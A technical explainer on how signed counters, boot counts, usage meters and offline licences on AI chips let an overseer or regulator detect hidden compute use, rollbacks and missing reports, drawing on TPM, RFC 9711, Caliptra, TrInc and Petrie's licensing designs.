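Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since even a one-second delay between continents would not matter to a chip that raises its counter once an hour. However, the owner controls the connection and can cut the chips off from the outside machines. The chips would then have to stop working or continue without a protected counter.

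An overseer can also store the latest reported value itself, much as a client does in LCM, and would then detect any lower value without a quorum. But it would not detect a rollback to the last reported state, and the count would then omit whatever the chip did after that report.

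## Counters and sequence numbers in signed reports

An overseer that stores the last value a chip reported can detect a count that has gone down. It needs additional numbers signed by the chip to detect a restart, a missing report or a stretch of unreported work.

### An hourly report with three numbers

Suppose an AI chip sends its overseer a signed report every hour containing three numbers. The sequence number rises by one with each report, and the boot count rises by one each time the chip starts. The cumulative cycle count comes from the chip's usage meter, a protected tally of the clock cycles the chip has spent working since it was new. The overseer has the following two reports from one chip and none from the time between them.

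| Report | Boot count | Cumulative cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 14 | 2.000 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1,206 | 15 | 2.010 × 10¹⁵ |

Five reports are missing, numbers 1,201 to 1,205. Between the reports on either side of the gap, the boot count rose by one and the meter rose by 1.0 × 10¹³ cycles. A power failure could produce these figures, and so could an owner trying to hide something.

Each number covers something the others miss. If a chip restarts between two reports and neither is lost, only the boot count shows the restart. A broken network can lose reports without any restart. The meter is cumulative, so report 1,206 still includes any work the meter recorded in the five missing hours. If each report gave only its own hour's work, that work would be missing from the overseer's total.

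None of the four report formats described below has all three numbers as standard.

### Reset and restart counts in a TPM 2.0 quote

A quote is a TPM's signed statement about the software a machine has loaded. According to the tutorial *TPM2_Quote()*, the TPM hashes the measurement registers that the caller selects, then signs the hash together with some metadata and any data the caller supplies. The overseer's nonce is included in the data the caller supplies.

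The metadata includes a block of clock information with four fields, listed in wolfSSL's *TPMS_CLOCK_INFO*: a 64-bit clock, a 32-bit reset count, a 32-bit restart count and a flag named "safe". Under TCG's specification, the reset count rises when the machine starts afresh after a normal shutdown or a power cut. The restart count rises when the machine wakes from sleep or hibernation, and returns to zero at the next reset. The flag shows whether a power cut may have set the clock back.

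An overseer would subtract each of the two counts in the previous quote from the same count in the new one. If the reset count has risen by one, the machine has started afresh once. For privacy, the TPM adds an offset to both counts unless the signing key belongs to one of two privileged groups of keys. The offset hides the total number of times the machine has started, but it stays the same for a given key, so the differences are still correct.

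Clearing the TPM sets the reset count back to zero, so it is not a monotonic counter. An owner can normally clear the TPM, though this also sets the clock back to zero. The TPM2_GetTime command signs the same block together with the number of milliseconds since the TPM's time circuit last reset, according to *Class TPMS_TIME_INFO*.

These counts describe the TPM, which is usually a separate part on the server's main board. A server with eight AI chips may have only one TPM, and an owner can reset any of the chips without changing the TPM's reset count. Someone can also move a chip to another server, whose TPM has a separate history.

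A quote has no sequence number. A program could put one in the caller's data, but the TPM would sign whatever number the program supplied. A signed reading of one of the TPM's monotonic counters is safer, but the TPM increments the counter and signs the reading in separate commands. Software can therefore obtain two signed readings of the same value, each with a different message in the caller's data.

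### Boot count, boot seed and uptime in RFC 9711

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has a general format for attestation that is not tied to one kind of chip. IETF's *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, published in 2025 as RFC 9711, defines a signed message made up of labelled statements called claims. Three of the claims help an overseer to follow restarts:

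- "uptime" is the number of seconds since the device last started.
- "bootcount" is the number of times the device has started.
- "bootseed" is a value created at each start, which allows a checker to tell reports from different sessions apart.

The uptime in a single report shows when the chip last restarted. If a chip signs a report at noon with an uptime of 10,800 seconds, it started at nine. The boot count shows whether the chip restarted any other times since the overseer last heard from it.

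The boot seed is a check on the boot count. If two reports give the same boot count but different seeds, the chip has restarted without the count going up, so either its stored count failed or someone restored an old copy. Restoring an old copy is possible because the standard requires only that the count be kept in persistent storage. An ordinary file would satisfy that, and the owner could roll it back. The seed is usually public, so it cannot also serve as a secret.

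All three claims are optional. A missing claim means only that the device does not report that information, so an overseer can't treat a missing boot count as suspicious unless it has required one. It can do so in a profile, a document that sets which options a group of users will adopt. The IETF's example is a phone profile that requires the make and model but forbids the phone's location. An overseer would also have to define new claims in its profile, because the standard has none for a report's sequence number or for the amount of work a chip has done. The Open Compute Project has written a profile meant to give data-centre devices from different vendors a common format for evidence.

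A profile for the hourly reports should also require a new reading of each counter, because some claims may contain data that the device stored days before it signed the token. The standard has two kinds of identifier, and the profile should use the permanent one. The other may change when a device changes hands or goes through a factory reset, and an overseer that filed reports under it could then mistake an old chip for a new one with a new series of numbers.

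When a server contains several devices, its token can contain a separate set of claims for each one, but a device does not inherit claims from the token around it. The server's boot count is therefore no evidence about the AI chip. A chip with its own signing key can produce its own token, which the server places inside the larger one. The outer signature then ties the two together. If the server sent them side by side instead, an attacker could replace the chip's token with a good one from another device.

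### Reset counters in Caliptra

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust, a small unit inside a chip that starts before the rest, measures the firmware and holds the chip's identity keys. It has 32 measurement registers. CHIPS Alliance's *runtime spec* describes a quote command that takes a nonce from the caller and returns the values of all the registers, the nonce, a 32-bit reset counter for each register, a digest and a signature.

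According to that description, the digest covers the register values and the nonce. The description does not list the reset counters, so an overseer should assume that software between Caliptra and the network could change them without invalidating the signature.

A checker can test such a counter indirectly by using it to recompute a hash. CHIPS Alliance also specifies a reboot counter for each component, and a "journey" measurement that accumulates by hashing at each change. The reset counters in the quote appear to serve this purpose. In the specification's example, a component starts with firmware A and its counter at 0. A reset raises the counter to 1, an update to firmware B raises it to 2, and two more resets raise it to 4. The journey measurement is the chained hash of A, A, B, B, B. The checker has a log of the updates, with the counter value at each, but no log of the resets, so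 it uses the final counter value to work out how many times to repeat each entry. If someone lowered the 4 to 3, the checker would compute the hash of A, A, B, B, which would not match.

The check works only if a signature covers the journey value, the overseer has the log of updates, and the firmware tells Caliptra about each change. A separate command raises the reset counter of whichever register the caller names, and if the firmware never sends that command, the counter does not change.

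These counters don't record power cuts either. In the example, the counter is 0 at a cold boot, when the chip starts from no power. If an overseer sees 4 and then 1, it can infer a cold boot, assuming the values are genuine. But if it sees 1 and then 2, the chip may have reset once, or it may have lost power and then reset twice.

### What NVIDIA's GPU reports contain

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, which run much AI training, can also sign attestation reports. In the forum question *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes the process. The checker sends a nonce, and the driver passes the request to a processor on the GPU, which returns signed measurements. The checker then validates the GPU's certificate and signature, and compares the measurements with reference files for the driver and the vBIOS, the GPU's startup firmware.

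NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what its verifiers report after these checks. Version 3.0 has 31 claims about each GPU, including its model and permanent identifier, the driver and vBIOS versions, whether the nonce and measurements match, the state of the certificates, and whether secure boot and debugging are on. None of the claims gives a boot count, boot seed, uptime, sequence number or usage figure.

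Several of the claims, such as the permanent identifier, have the same names as in RFC 9711. NVIDIA could therefore add that standard's boot count and uptime claims without inventing a new format, provided the GPU signed the values.

The list describes the verifiers' output, so the raw report could still contain a counter that the verifiers don't pass on. Outsiders would find this hard to check because most elements of NVIDIA's confidential computing system for GPUs are closed, according to the security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Even if such a counter exists, an overseer could not rely on it while it is undocumented.

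| Report | Restarts | Time since start | Sequence number | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM 2.0 quote | Reset and restart counts for the TPM | Through a separate signed command | None | None |
| Entity Attestation Token | Boot count and seed, both optional | Uptime, optional | Only if a profile adds one | Only if a profile adds it |
| Caliptra quote | A reset counter for each register, apparently outside the signed digest | None | None | None |
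| NVIDIA GPU claims | None | None | None | None |
| Hourly report in the example | Boot count | None | Yes | Cumulative cycles |

With current reports, an overseer could send a GPU a new nonce every hour and number the replies itself. Each reply would show that the GPU was running approved software at the time, but would not show what work it did between replies.

### TrInc: signing the old value with the new

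A chip that numbers its own reports needs a counter that it can tie to each message. In a simple design, the chip signs each message together with the counter's new value. If report 11 arrives right after report 8, the overseer cannot tell from the signatures whether the chip ever signed messages numbered 9 and 10.

In *TrInc* (2009), Levin, Douceur and colleagues proposed a small trusted component that signs the previous value as well. They designed it for networks whose members may lie by sending different messages to different peers. The component holds a signing key and one or more counters. When a machine wants to send a message, it gives the component the message's hash *h* and the new value *c*′ that it wants for the counter. If *c*′ is lower than the current value *c*, the component refuses. Otherwise it signs

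⟨*I*, *i*, *c*, *c*′, *h*⟩

and sets the counter to *c*′. Here *I* identifies the component and *i* the counter. The signing and the increase happen in one operation, so nobody can get a second message signed as the one that moved the counter to *c*′.

Suppose the counter stands at 8 and the machine requests 11. The signed record contains the pair (8, 11), which proves that no message has the number 9 or 10. The counter cannot go back, so the machine can't fill that gap later with a more convenient message.

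If the signed pair is (10, 11) instead, an earlier record must exist that brought the counter to 10. The overseer knows this record is missing and can ask for it.

TrInc also accepts a request in which *c*′ equals *c*. The counter does not change, and the component signs its current value together with a nonce, which replaces the message hash. This lets a checker learn the latest number without adding to the sequence.

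The component signs any hash it receives, so it guarantees that messages are unique and in order, but not that they are true. For usage reports, the hash would have to come directly from the protected meter, which would probably mean building both into the same part of the chip. The counter also needs non-volatile memory, which has the usual problems of wear and interrupted writes.

### Hash-chained reports

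A chip can also chain its reports, as LCM chains operations, by putting a hash of the previous report in each new one. If *d*ₙ is the data in report *n*, the report is

*R*ₙ = (*n*, *d*ₙ, Hash(*R*ₙ₋₁)),

and the chip signs all of it. Anyone who holds report 1,206 then holds a fingerprint of report 1,205, which contains a fingerprint of 1,204, and so on back to the first.

This lets an overseer accept late reports without trusting whoever stored them. If the owner of the chip in the example later sends reports 1,201 to 1,205, the overseer checks that each report from 1,201 to 1,206 contains the hash of the one before it. If they all do, the late reports are the ones in the chip's history when it signed 1,206.

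Each report contains a hash of the previous one. Signatures alone would prevent anyone from altering an old report, so this hash chain matters mainly when the chip has signed two reports with the same number, as can happen in a cloning or rollback attack. For example, one version of report 1,203 might record heavy work and the other an idle hour. Once the overseer has report 1,204, only one version of report 1,203 will match the hash it contains.

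To continue the chain after a restart, the chip must save the hash of its last report with its other state. If the owner rolls that state back, the next report the chip signs will contain the hash of an earlier report. An overseer that already has another report containing the same hash has proof of a fork, as a client does in LCM.

Caliptra already uses a chain of this kind for firmware. CHIPS Alliance explains the purpose with two devices that both run version C. One updated directly from version A, while the other passed through version B, which has a known flaw. A measurement of the current firmware is the same on both, so Caliptra also hashes each version into a cumulative register when that version loads. A log of the versions accompanies the signed value, and the checker replays the log and compares the result with the register. The log needs no protection, because leaving out version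 B would give a different result. Even a malicious version B could not remove its own trace from the register.

The registers lose their contents when the power goes off, so this history reaches back only to the last cold boot. An overseer that wants an unbroken chain of hourly reports over several years needs the chip to keep the last hash in non-volatile memory.

### Truncation and regular check-ins

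Truncation means withholding the latest reports in a sequence. It leaves no gap, because a gap shows only when a later report arrives. Suppose an owner sends reports 1 to 1,200 and withholds the rest. The overseer has every number in that range, each signature is valid and each hash matches. TrInc doesn't detect this either, because the pair of counter values in report 1,200 was correct when the chip signed it.

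Shortening Caliptra's log doesn't hide entries from the checker, because the checker also receives the current register value, signed together with the nonce it sent. The overseer of an AI chip can likewise send a nonce and ask for the latest sequence number. If the last report it received was number 1,200 and the reply gives 1,206, at least six reports are outstanding. But the owner can block the request or the reply.

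The remedy is to require reports at regular times, even when the chip has done no work. Otherwise, the overseer cannot tell an idle chip from one whose owner is blocking its reports. If a report is due every hour, the overseer can see when one is missing. Brandenburger and colleagues suggested sending empty requests at regular intervals for a similar reason.

The reporting interval sets how long an owner can conceal work before anyone asks about it. If reports are due hourly and the overseer enquires after three consecutive reports are missed, the owner has three hours. Shorter intervals reduce this time, but brief network faults then cause more enquiries. The volume of data is manageable, since 100,000 chips reporting hourly would send about 28 reports a second.

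An owner might try to stockpile reports. If the chip has no trusted clock, software could request 24 "hourly" reports in a few minutes and send them one by one over the next day while the chip does other work. The overseer can prevent this by including a new nonce in each acknowledgement and requiring it in the next report. The chip then cannot sign an acceptable report 1,202 until the overseer has received report 1,201.

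During a real network failure, the chip gets no new nonces. It can still sign and store its hourly reports, each including the last nonce it received, and send them when the connection returns. The overseer can use the hash chain to check their order, but cannot tell exactly when the chip signed each one.

### NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence is the closest existing service to regular check-ins for AI chips. NVIDIA offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs to help them find faults and idle capacity in their own machines. In an earlier announcement, NVIDIA described the service as opt-in and said that customers install it themselves.

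The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each host machine. The agent sends data on the GPUs' use, power, temperature and errors to a cloud service run by NVIDIA, where the customer can view it on a dashboard. NVIDIA has released the agent's source code so that customers can inspect what it collects.

The service also checks the integrity of the GPUs, once a day or on demand. The agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to NVIDIA's attestation service, which compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. This works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Fleet Intelligence monitors the older Hopper GPUs without attestation.

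As NVIDIA describes it, the GPU's signature covers measurements of its configuration, while the usage figures come from monitoring software on the host. An owner could therefore mislead an overseer by changing the monitoring software, or the software it relies on, to report low usage from a GPU that still passes its integrity check.

NVIDIA doesn't explain in its announcements what happens if the agent stops. The agent is read-only, and NVIDIA states that its GPUs have no kill switches, so the GPUs should keep working after the data stops arriving. This is sensible for a customer watching its own machines, because a fault in the monitoring software should not interrupt the work. An overseer, however, would have no sequence number or boot count to show how long a GPU ran unobserved. With one integrity check a day, nearly 24 hours might also pass between the agent stopping and the first missed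 attestation.

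## Usage meters and licences for AI chips

An owner who stops NVIDIA's monitoring agent can keep computing, but under offline licensing the chip halts unless its owner keeps supplying it with signed licences. CNAS (2024) proposed a security module on every data-centre AI chip that would block the chip if it had no up-to-date operating licence. The chip checks each licence itself, so it needs no connection to the regulator while it works. It must, however, keep a record of which licences it has already used and how much work the current one still allows.

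### Petrie's licence, step by step

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed the simplest version he could, so that manufacturers might add it to existing chips through a firmware update. A licence is a small file containing a number of clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a licence number. The regulator signs the file with its private key. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, and a chip uses it as follows:

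1. After starting up and checking its own firmware, the chip looks for a licence in its non-volatile memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example) and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records its number as used, then adds its cycles to the usage meter and starts work.
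5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The chip must finish the record in step 4 before it starts work. Otherwise, the owner could cut the power before the record was complete and present the same licence again.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track the time a chip is in use. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a licence could limit, including arithmetic operations, data moved to memory and energy. Counting these would reveal more about the kind of work a chip is doing, but Petrie only wanted to switch chips on or off.

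An owner might tamper with the wires that feed the meter, or find a way to run the chip without the check against the allowance. Petrie suggests keeping several meters, comparing them, and penalising any mismatch, for example by discarding the rest of the licence. He would also tie the check against the allowance to operations that the chip performs often and cannot easily avoid.

Anyone who obtains the regulator's private key can write unlimited licences, so Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which applies signed compute budgets to AI agents, concludes that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority.

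### Reusing a licence by restoring the flash

If a chip keeps its record of used licences in ordinary flash memory, the owner can reuse a licence the way Skorobogatov reset the iPhone 5c's passcode count. The owner copies the flash while the highest licence number recorded there is 40, uses up licence 41 and writes the copy back. Licence 41 then passes every check again.

Petrie therefore prefers to record used licences in fuses, with the same kind of one-way counter that many chips use to block old firmware. Licensing depends on the firmware counter anyway, because an owner who could lower it could load firmware from before the licensing update.

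O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any licence number lower than the last one used. Read literally, this rule would let the chip accept the last licence again. Petrie's rule requires a higher number. If the chip keeps its count in fuses, each burnt fuse raises the count by one, so a licence that skips numbers can still be reused. For example, if the count is at 40 and the regulator issues licence 50, a chip that burns only one fuse per use will accept that licence ten times. To prevent this, the chip must either burn ten fuses at once or accept only the next number in sequence.

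### How long the fuses last

Petrie estimates that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. At an illustrative 1.7 billion cycles a second, a licence of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts about 6.8 days of continuous use. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses would stop for good after 681 days, or less than two years. For the chip to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days, or 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles.

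| Spare fuses | Chip's life with licences of 10¹⁵ cycles | Licence length needed for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 204 days | 61 days |
| 100 | 1.9 years | 18 days |
| 300 | 5.6 years | 6 days |

These figures assume the chip never restarts. In Petrie's design, the meter returns to zero when the power goes off, so the owner loses the rest of the licence and the next start burns another fuse. A chip that restarted every 30 days would use two 18-day licences between restarts, and 100 fuses would last about four years instead of five.

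The chip could save its remaining budget instead, but the owner could then roll it back, for example by restoring a copy from the first day of the licence. Petrie notes that this approach would need memory that only the chip can rewrite.

Longer licences use fewer fuses but weaken the regulator's control. If a regulator stops issuing licences in an emergency, a chip that has just started an 18-day licence can run for another 18 days. With only 30 fuses, licences would have to be longer, and the delay could be two months.

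### Asking the regulator at each start

For chips without protected memory, Petrie proposes an alternative that needs no record of past licences. Each time it starts, the chip generates a request containing a nonce. The owner forwards the request to the regulator, which signs it. The chip then allows a fixed number of operations before it needs a new licence. Because the chip rejects old replies, the owner gains nothing by restoring an earlier copy of its flash memory.

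The drawback is that a chip cannot resume work after a restart until the regulator has answered. The regulator could answer automatically for chips it has already approved, but after a power failure in a large data centre, every chip would send a request at once. At a site with no internet connection, someone would have to carry the requests out and the replies back.

Petrie's later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, builds this exchange into the hardware. It places thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic, such as a switch that routes data. A block's allowance starts at zero when the power comes on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls by one with each operation. Each block generates its own 128-bit random number and needs its own licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging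 the logic beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of NVIDIA's H100 AI chip.

Random number generators are hard to check, and one that repeats its output would let old licences work again. Petrie suggests that some blocks use a stored count instead. Each block would combine its identity with the number of licences it has used, giving a value that never repeats. Antifuses, which are one-way bits like fuses, would store the count, and 2,000 of them would cover daily licences for five years. A chip designed for licensing can therefore avoid the shortage that limits a firmware update.

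However, writing an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie acknowledges that an attacker may be able to disable the source. The count would then stay the same and the last licence would remain valid. A block could guard against this by reading the bit back before it raises the allowance.

### Keeping a running total through a power cut

A running total that a chip reports to an overseer must survive a power failure, because a dishonest owner could otherwise cut the power to hide work the chip has done. A licence meter does not need to keep its count when the power fails, because the owner bears the loss.

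A cycle count rises too quickly for the chip to write every change to flash. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the count in fast working memory and copying it to flash once an hour. A capacitor would store enough energy for one last copy when the power fails. Without a capacitor, the chip can add a fixed amount to the saved total each time it starts. They warn that this method cannot give an exact count of a fast-rising quantity.

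A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second completes 6.12 × 10¹² cycles in an hour. Suppose its last hourly save recorded 2.000 × 10¹⁵ cycles and the power fails 20 minutes later. By then, the chip has completed another 2.04 × 10¹² cycles.

- If it restarts from the saved figure, those cycles disappear from the total.
- If it adds a full hour at the restart, the total becomes 2.00612 × 10¹⁵, which is 4.08 × 10¹² too high.

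Without rounding up, an owner could cut the power 59 minutes after each start. The chip would run almost continuously, but its total would stay the same and only its boot count would rise. Rounding up prevents this because every power cut adds at least as many cycles to the total as it could hide. However, the total then jumps by up to an hour's cycles at each unexpected restart even if the owner is honest, much as a TPM's hybrid counter does.

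A capacitor avoids both errors as long as it works, but an owner with access to the board might remove it. The safest design probably uses the capacitor's final save when there is one and rounds up when there isn't. The amount added by rounding up must cover an hour at the chip's highest clock speed. Saving after a fixed number of cycles instead of every hour would make this automatic.

An overseer has to know which rule a chip follows after a restart. In the earlier example of hourly reports, the meter rose by 1.0 × 10¹³ cycles across a gap that contained one restart. If the chip rounds up by an hour, the real work was between 3.9 × 10¹² and 1.0 × 10¹³ cycles, or 38 to 98 minutes at 1.7 billion cycles a second. If it restarts from the last hourly save, the real work was between 1.0 × 10¹³ and 1.6 × 10¹³ cycles, or 98 to 158 minutes. The boot count shows how many times to apply the correction.

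### Stockpiled licences

An owner who expects the regulator to stop issuing licences could hoard them. Petrie wants chips to be able to store several licences so that work doesn't stop at every renewal, but this also makes hoarding easy. Fifty unused licences of 10¹⁵ cycles each would keep a chip running for about 340 days.

He proposes that the regulator require a signed report of the licences used before it issues more. If it has issued licences up to number 45 and the chip reports 41 as the last one used, the owner has four unused licences, enough for about 27 days of work. A limit of two unused licences would reduce that to about two weeks. The report also needs to include a nonce.

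O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving licences an expiry date, which requires a clock in the chip that the owner cannot slow down. With the embedded blocks, a licence works only for the random number a block is currently holding, so an owner cannot save one for use after a restart. But each new licence adds to the block's remaining allowance. An owner could therefore build up allowance by leaving a chip switched on and idle, unless the authority limited how often it issued licences or the block capped the total.

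Regulators can also use licence renewal to obtain other reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests renewing licences only if chips report their activity or location. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers chips that sign certificates describing their workloads, and gives two safeguards against owners withholding some of them. Chips could keep a protected count of the certificates they have produced, which would reveal any that were missing. They could also restrict their own functions unless they got confirmation that someone had received the latest certificates.

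The second method also addresses truncation. If the regulator sends licence 42 only after receiving the reports for licence 41, an owner who stops reporting can use the chips only until their existing licences run out.

### What AI chips can do now

Offline licensing for AI chips remains a proposal. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight plans for international AI agreements and found firmware-based licensing in three. One of these, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that some of its mechanisms, particularly those that need new hardware, are not ready to deploy.

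In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take about three months and that chips could support licensing within a year. He relied on NVIDIA's public description of the H100, which mentions firmware checks and protection against old firmware. That implies some protected memory, but he could not tell how much was free. In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering as needing research, his category for plausible mechanisms with no working prototype. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take four more years to spread. The estimates cover different things, since Petrie's licence needs only a cycle count and new firmware, while Ansari's category includes dedicated hardware for counting arithmetic operations.

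The H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. Its designers intended these counters for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can reset such counters. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a determined owner, and would use them only where the owner cooperates. For stricter uses, he prefers a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. This gives designers one place to protect but creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published its effect on speed.

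*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that neither the host machine nor the GPU is trustworthy. The paper looks for signs of heavy use in how long computations take and how the GPU's memory behaves, as a complement to other checks. This avoids relying on the chip's own counters, but the evidence is only correlated with use, so it is much weaker than a protected total.

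Intel On Demand already lets customers unlock extra features on some Xeon server processors with a licence (Intel, 2022). According to the Linux kernel documentation, software writes the licence to the processor's non-volatile memory, the hardware checks it, and the feature becomes fully active after a cold reboot. The processor also keeps a meter certificate with its identity, a counter for each metered feature and an "ever incrementing" count of the time it has been powered up, in seconds by default. It can sign a hash of the memory that holds the certificate, so a remote checker can detect changes to the figures.

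On Demand shows that a manufacturer can ship licence checks and signed meters in a commercial processor. But its licences unlock features, whereas Petrie's grant a quantity of work. On Demand's reference count also measures only time, so the same count on an AI chip would rise by 3,600 in an hour whether the chip was training a model or idle.

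## What each break in a sequence proves

An overseer who finds five report numbers missing, or a meter reading lower than last week's, has to work out what could have caused it. Any firm conclusion rests on three assumptions:

1. Only the chip holds its signing key.
2. The chip runs the approved firmware, and that firmware works as intended. In particular, it raises the stored counter before it signs a report.
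3. Nobody can lower the counter.

The second assumption depends on the first, because the overseer relies on a signed attestation to learn which firmware a chip runs, and the attestation is worthless if someone else has the signing key. None of the three assumptions can be taken for granted. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the physical security of today's trusted execution environments was not designed for untrusted operators or sites that nobody inspects.

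If all three assumptions hold, a chip cannot report a lower value than before, sign two different reports with the same number, or return to zero. An overseer that sees any of these therefore knows that at least one assumption has failed, but not which one. Skipped numbers, frozen counters, jumps in the boot count and silence are weaker evidence, because they can all occur while the assumptions hold.

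### Regressions, repeated numbers and returns to zero

Suppose a chip's meter read 2.010 × 10¹⁵ cycles in report 1,206, and the next report to arrive is number 1,203, with a reading of 2.004 × 10¹⁵. The report may just be late, in which case sorting the reports by sequence number removes the problem. The meter has actually gone backward only if the report contains a nonce issued after report 1,206 arrived.

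A regression could occur when a technician restores a backup of the chip's storage after a repair, or when the meter restarts from its last hourly save after a power cut. An owner who wants to hide work would cause either event on purpose. A power cut is a good explanation if only the meter fell, the boot count rose by one and the drop is less than an hour's work. The drop here, 6 × 10¹² cycles, is just under the 6.12 × 10¹² that this chip can complete in an hour. If the sequence number, boot count and meter all fell together, the chip has gone back to an older copy of its whole state.

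In either case, the overseer has learned that this chip's count can go down. The count may have gone down before without anyone noticing, so the highest total the overseer has received is only a minimum.

Two reports with the same number are evidence of a conflict only if their contents differ, as they do in the heavy and idle versions of report 1,203. If the contents are identical, someone has only sent the report twice. The overseer has to compare the contents rather than the signatures, because some signature schemes give a different signature each time they sign the same message.

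Faulty firmware can sign two conflicting reports with the same number if it signs before saving the raised counter and the power fails in between. A factory can also cause this conflict by mistakenly loading the same key into two chips. The hostile causes are a restored state file, a cloned enclave or an extracted key. If the two reports carry boot counts of 14 and 15, a crash is plausible. If they share a boot count and a boot seed, a crash cannot explain the conflict, and the more likely causes are two copies running at once, a firmware bug or a forger who copied the seed.

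Conflicting reports are unusually strong evidence because anyone with the chip's public key can check both signatures without trusting the overseer's records, whereas a missing report might have been lost by the overseer. A treaty body could therefore accept two conflicting reports as proof that an assumption has failed, but it could not tell from them who was responsible. The owner, a thief with the signing key, a manufacturer that kept a copy of that key, or a programmer who put two steps in the wrong order could each cause the same pair of reports.

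A counter that returns to zero has more innocent explanations than one that falls only part of the way. Some counters reset by design, such as Caliptra's reset counters, which return to zero at a cold boot. O'Gara and colleagues propose letting a licence meter reset when its owner renews the licence. A counter that is too small will also wrap round to zero. If it rises hourly, a 16-bit counter wraps after seven and a half years, while a 32-bit counter would take about 490,000 years.

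Repairs are harder to judge. If a technician replaces the AI chip, the new one signs with a new key, so the overseer sees one device stop reporting and another start from zero. The signatures are valid, but the old chip could be working somewhere else, and only someone who sees it can rule that out. If the technician replaces only the part that stores the counter, the chip signs a count of zero with the same key. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components so that they compare identifiers and refuse to run in a new combination, which would make the chip stop instead of restarting its count.

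When a counter returns to zero under the same key without a planned reset, the overseer can conclude that the chip has lost its stored history. The overseer still has the last reported total but no count of the work done between that report and the reset. It can only limit its estimate of that work to the most the chip could have done in that time.

### Skipped numbers, frozen counters, restarts and silence

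A skipped number shows little more than that the overseer has no report for it. The network may have dropped the report, or the disk that held outgoing reports may have failed. The chip may have crashed after raising its counter but before signing a report. In normal use, a TPM's hybrid counter can skip numbers after a power cut, and a counter that several programs share can leave gaps in each program's reports. The owner may also have deleted the report. If the counter is used only for reports and never jumps, the overseer can conclude that the chip used the number, but it learns nothing about what the report contained.

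A meter reading that does not change is hard to interpret. The chip may have been idle, a worn memory cell may have stuck at one value, or the owner may have disconnected the wires that feed the meter. The overseer can conclude only that the chip recorded no work. A second counter that tracks how long the chip has been switched on, like the one in Intel On Demand, would help a little. If that counter rises while the meter does not, the chip was on and either idle or unmetered. If neither rises, the fault is probably in the storage they share.

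The overseer can also test the meter by having the chip do a known amount of work. A minute at full speed should add about 10¹¹ cycles. But passing this test only shows that the meter works now, because an owner could have reconnected it an hour earlier.

A jump in the boot count means the chip has started several times since its last report. A faulty power supply can cause dozens of restarts in a night, and repairs and firmware updates usually need a few. An owner might also restart a chip to load an old state file, to run different firmware or to exploit a meter that loses cycles at each power cut.

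The number of restarts between two reports affects what the overseer can still infer. Suppose firmware can change only at a restart, and each report attests the firmware that signed it. If the boot count goes from 14 to 15 between two reports, each session has a report attesting its firmware. If it goes from 14 to 16, all of session 15 falls between the reports, and the overseer has no evidence of what the chip ran during that session.

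Frequent restarts can also make the rise in the total almost useless as a measure of the chip's real work. If a meter adds an hour's cycles at each start, 12 restarts in six hours add 7.3 × 10¹³ cycles, twice what the chip could have done in that time.

The overseer learns least from silence, because a dead chip, a cut cable, a bankrupt owner and a secret training run all look the same from outside. It can conclude that no report arrived by the time it was due, and calculate the most work the chip could have done since. In 30 days, a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second completes 4.4 × 10¹⁵ cycles, more than twice the lifetime total in report 1,206. If the chip reports again, the silence becomes an ordinary gap with a number at each end, and the overseer can use the meter to narrow the range of work the chip could have done.

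### Five missing reports and one restart

In the running example, reports 1,201 to 1,205 are missing, and across the gap the boot count rose by one and the meter by 10¹³ cycles. A chip that is switched off signs nothing, so if it had been off for the whole gap, its next report would have been number 1,201. The next report was number 1,206, so the chip was running when each missing report fell due, unless its counter jumps at a restart. A power failure could still be the cause if it knocked out the network equipment for several hours while the chip restarted and went on signing.

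The rise of 10¹³ cycles equals about 1.6 hours of full-speed work out of six hours, though the restart makes that estimate uncertain by up to an hour either way. The cumulative total still includes this work. Because there was only one restart, every session also has an attested report.

But the overseer cannot tell when the chip did the work. It may have run at full capacity for an hour and a half, or at 27% of capacity for the whole six hours. The overseer also cannot tell from a count of cycles whether the chip was training a model or answering users' questions. If 10,000 chips showed the same gap, the overseer would know that they had done about 16,000 chip-hours of work. It could use that figure to check compliance with a limit on total computing, but not with a ban on using the chips for a particular purpose.

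### Gaps that can be filled later

If the owner still has the five reports, it can deliver them late, and the overseer can check them against the hash chain. The overseer then has the complete record and has lost only the chance to react while the work was going on. That could matter if a prohibited training run finishes before the reports arrive.

Nobody can fill the gap if the reports are lost, for example because they were in working memory when the power failed or on a disk that broke. The chip no longer has the hourly figures, so it cannot write the reports again, and the meter gives only the total for the whole period.

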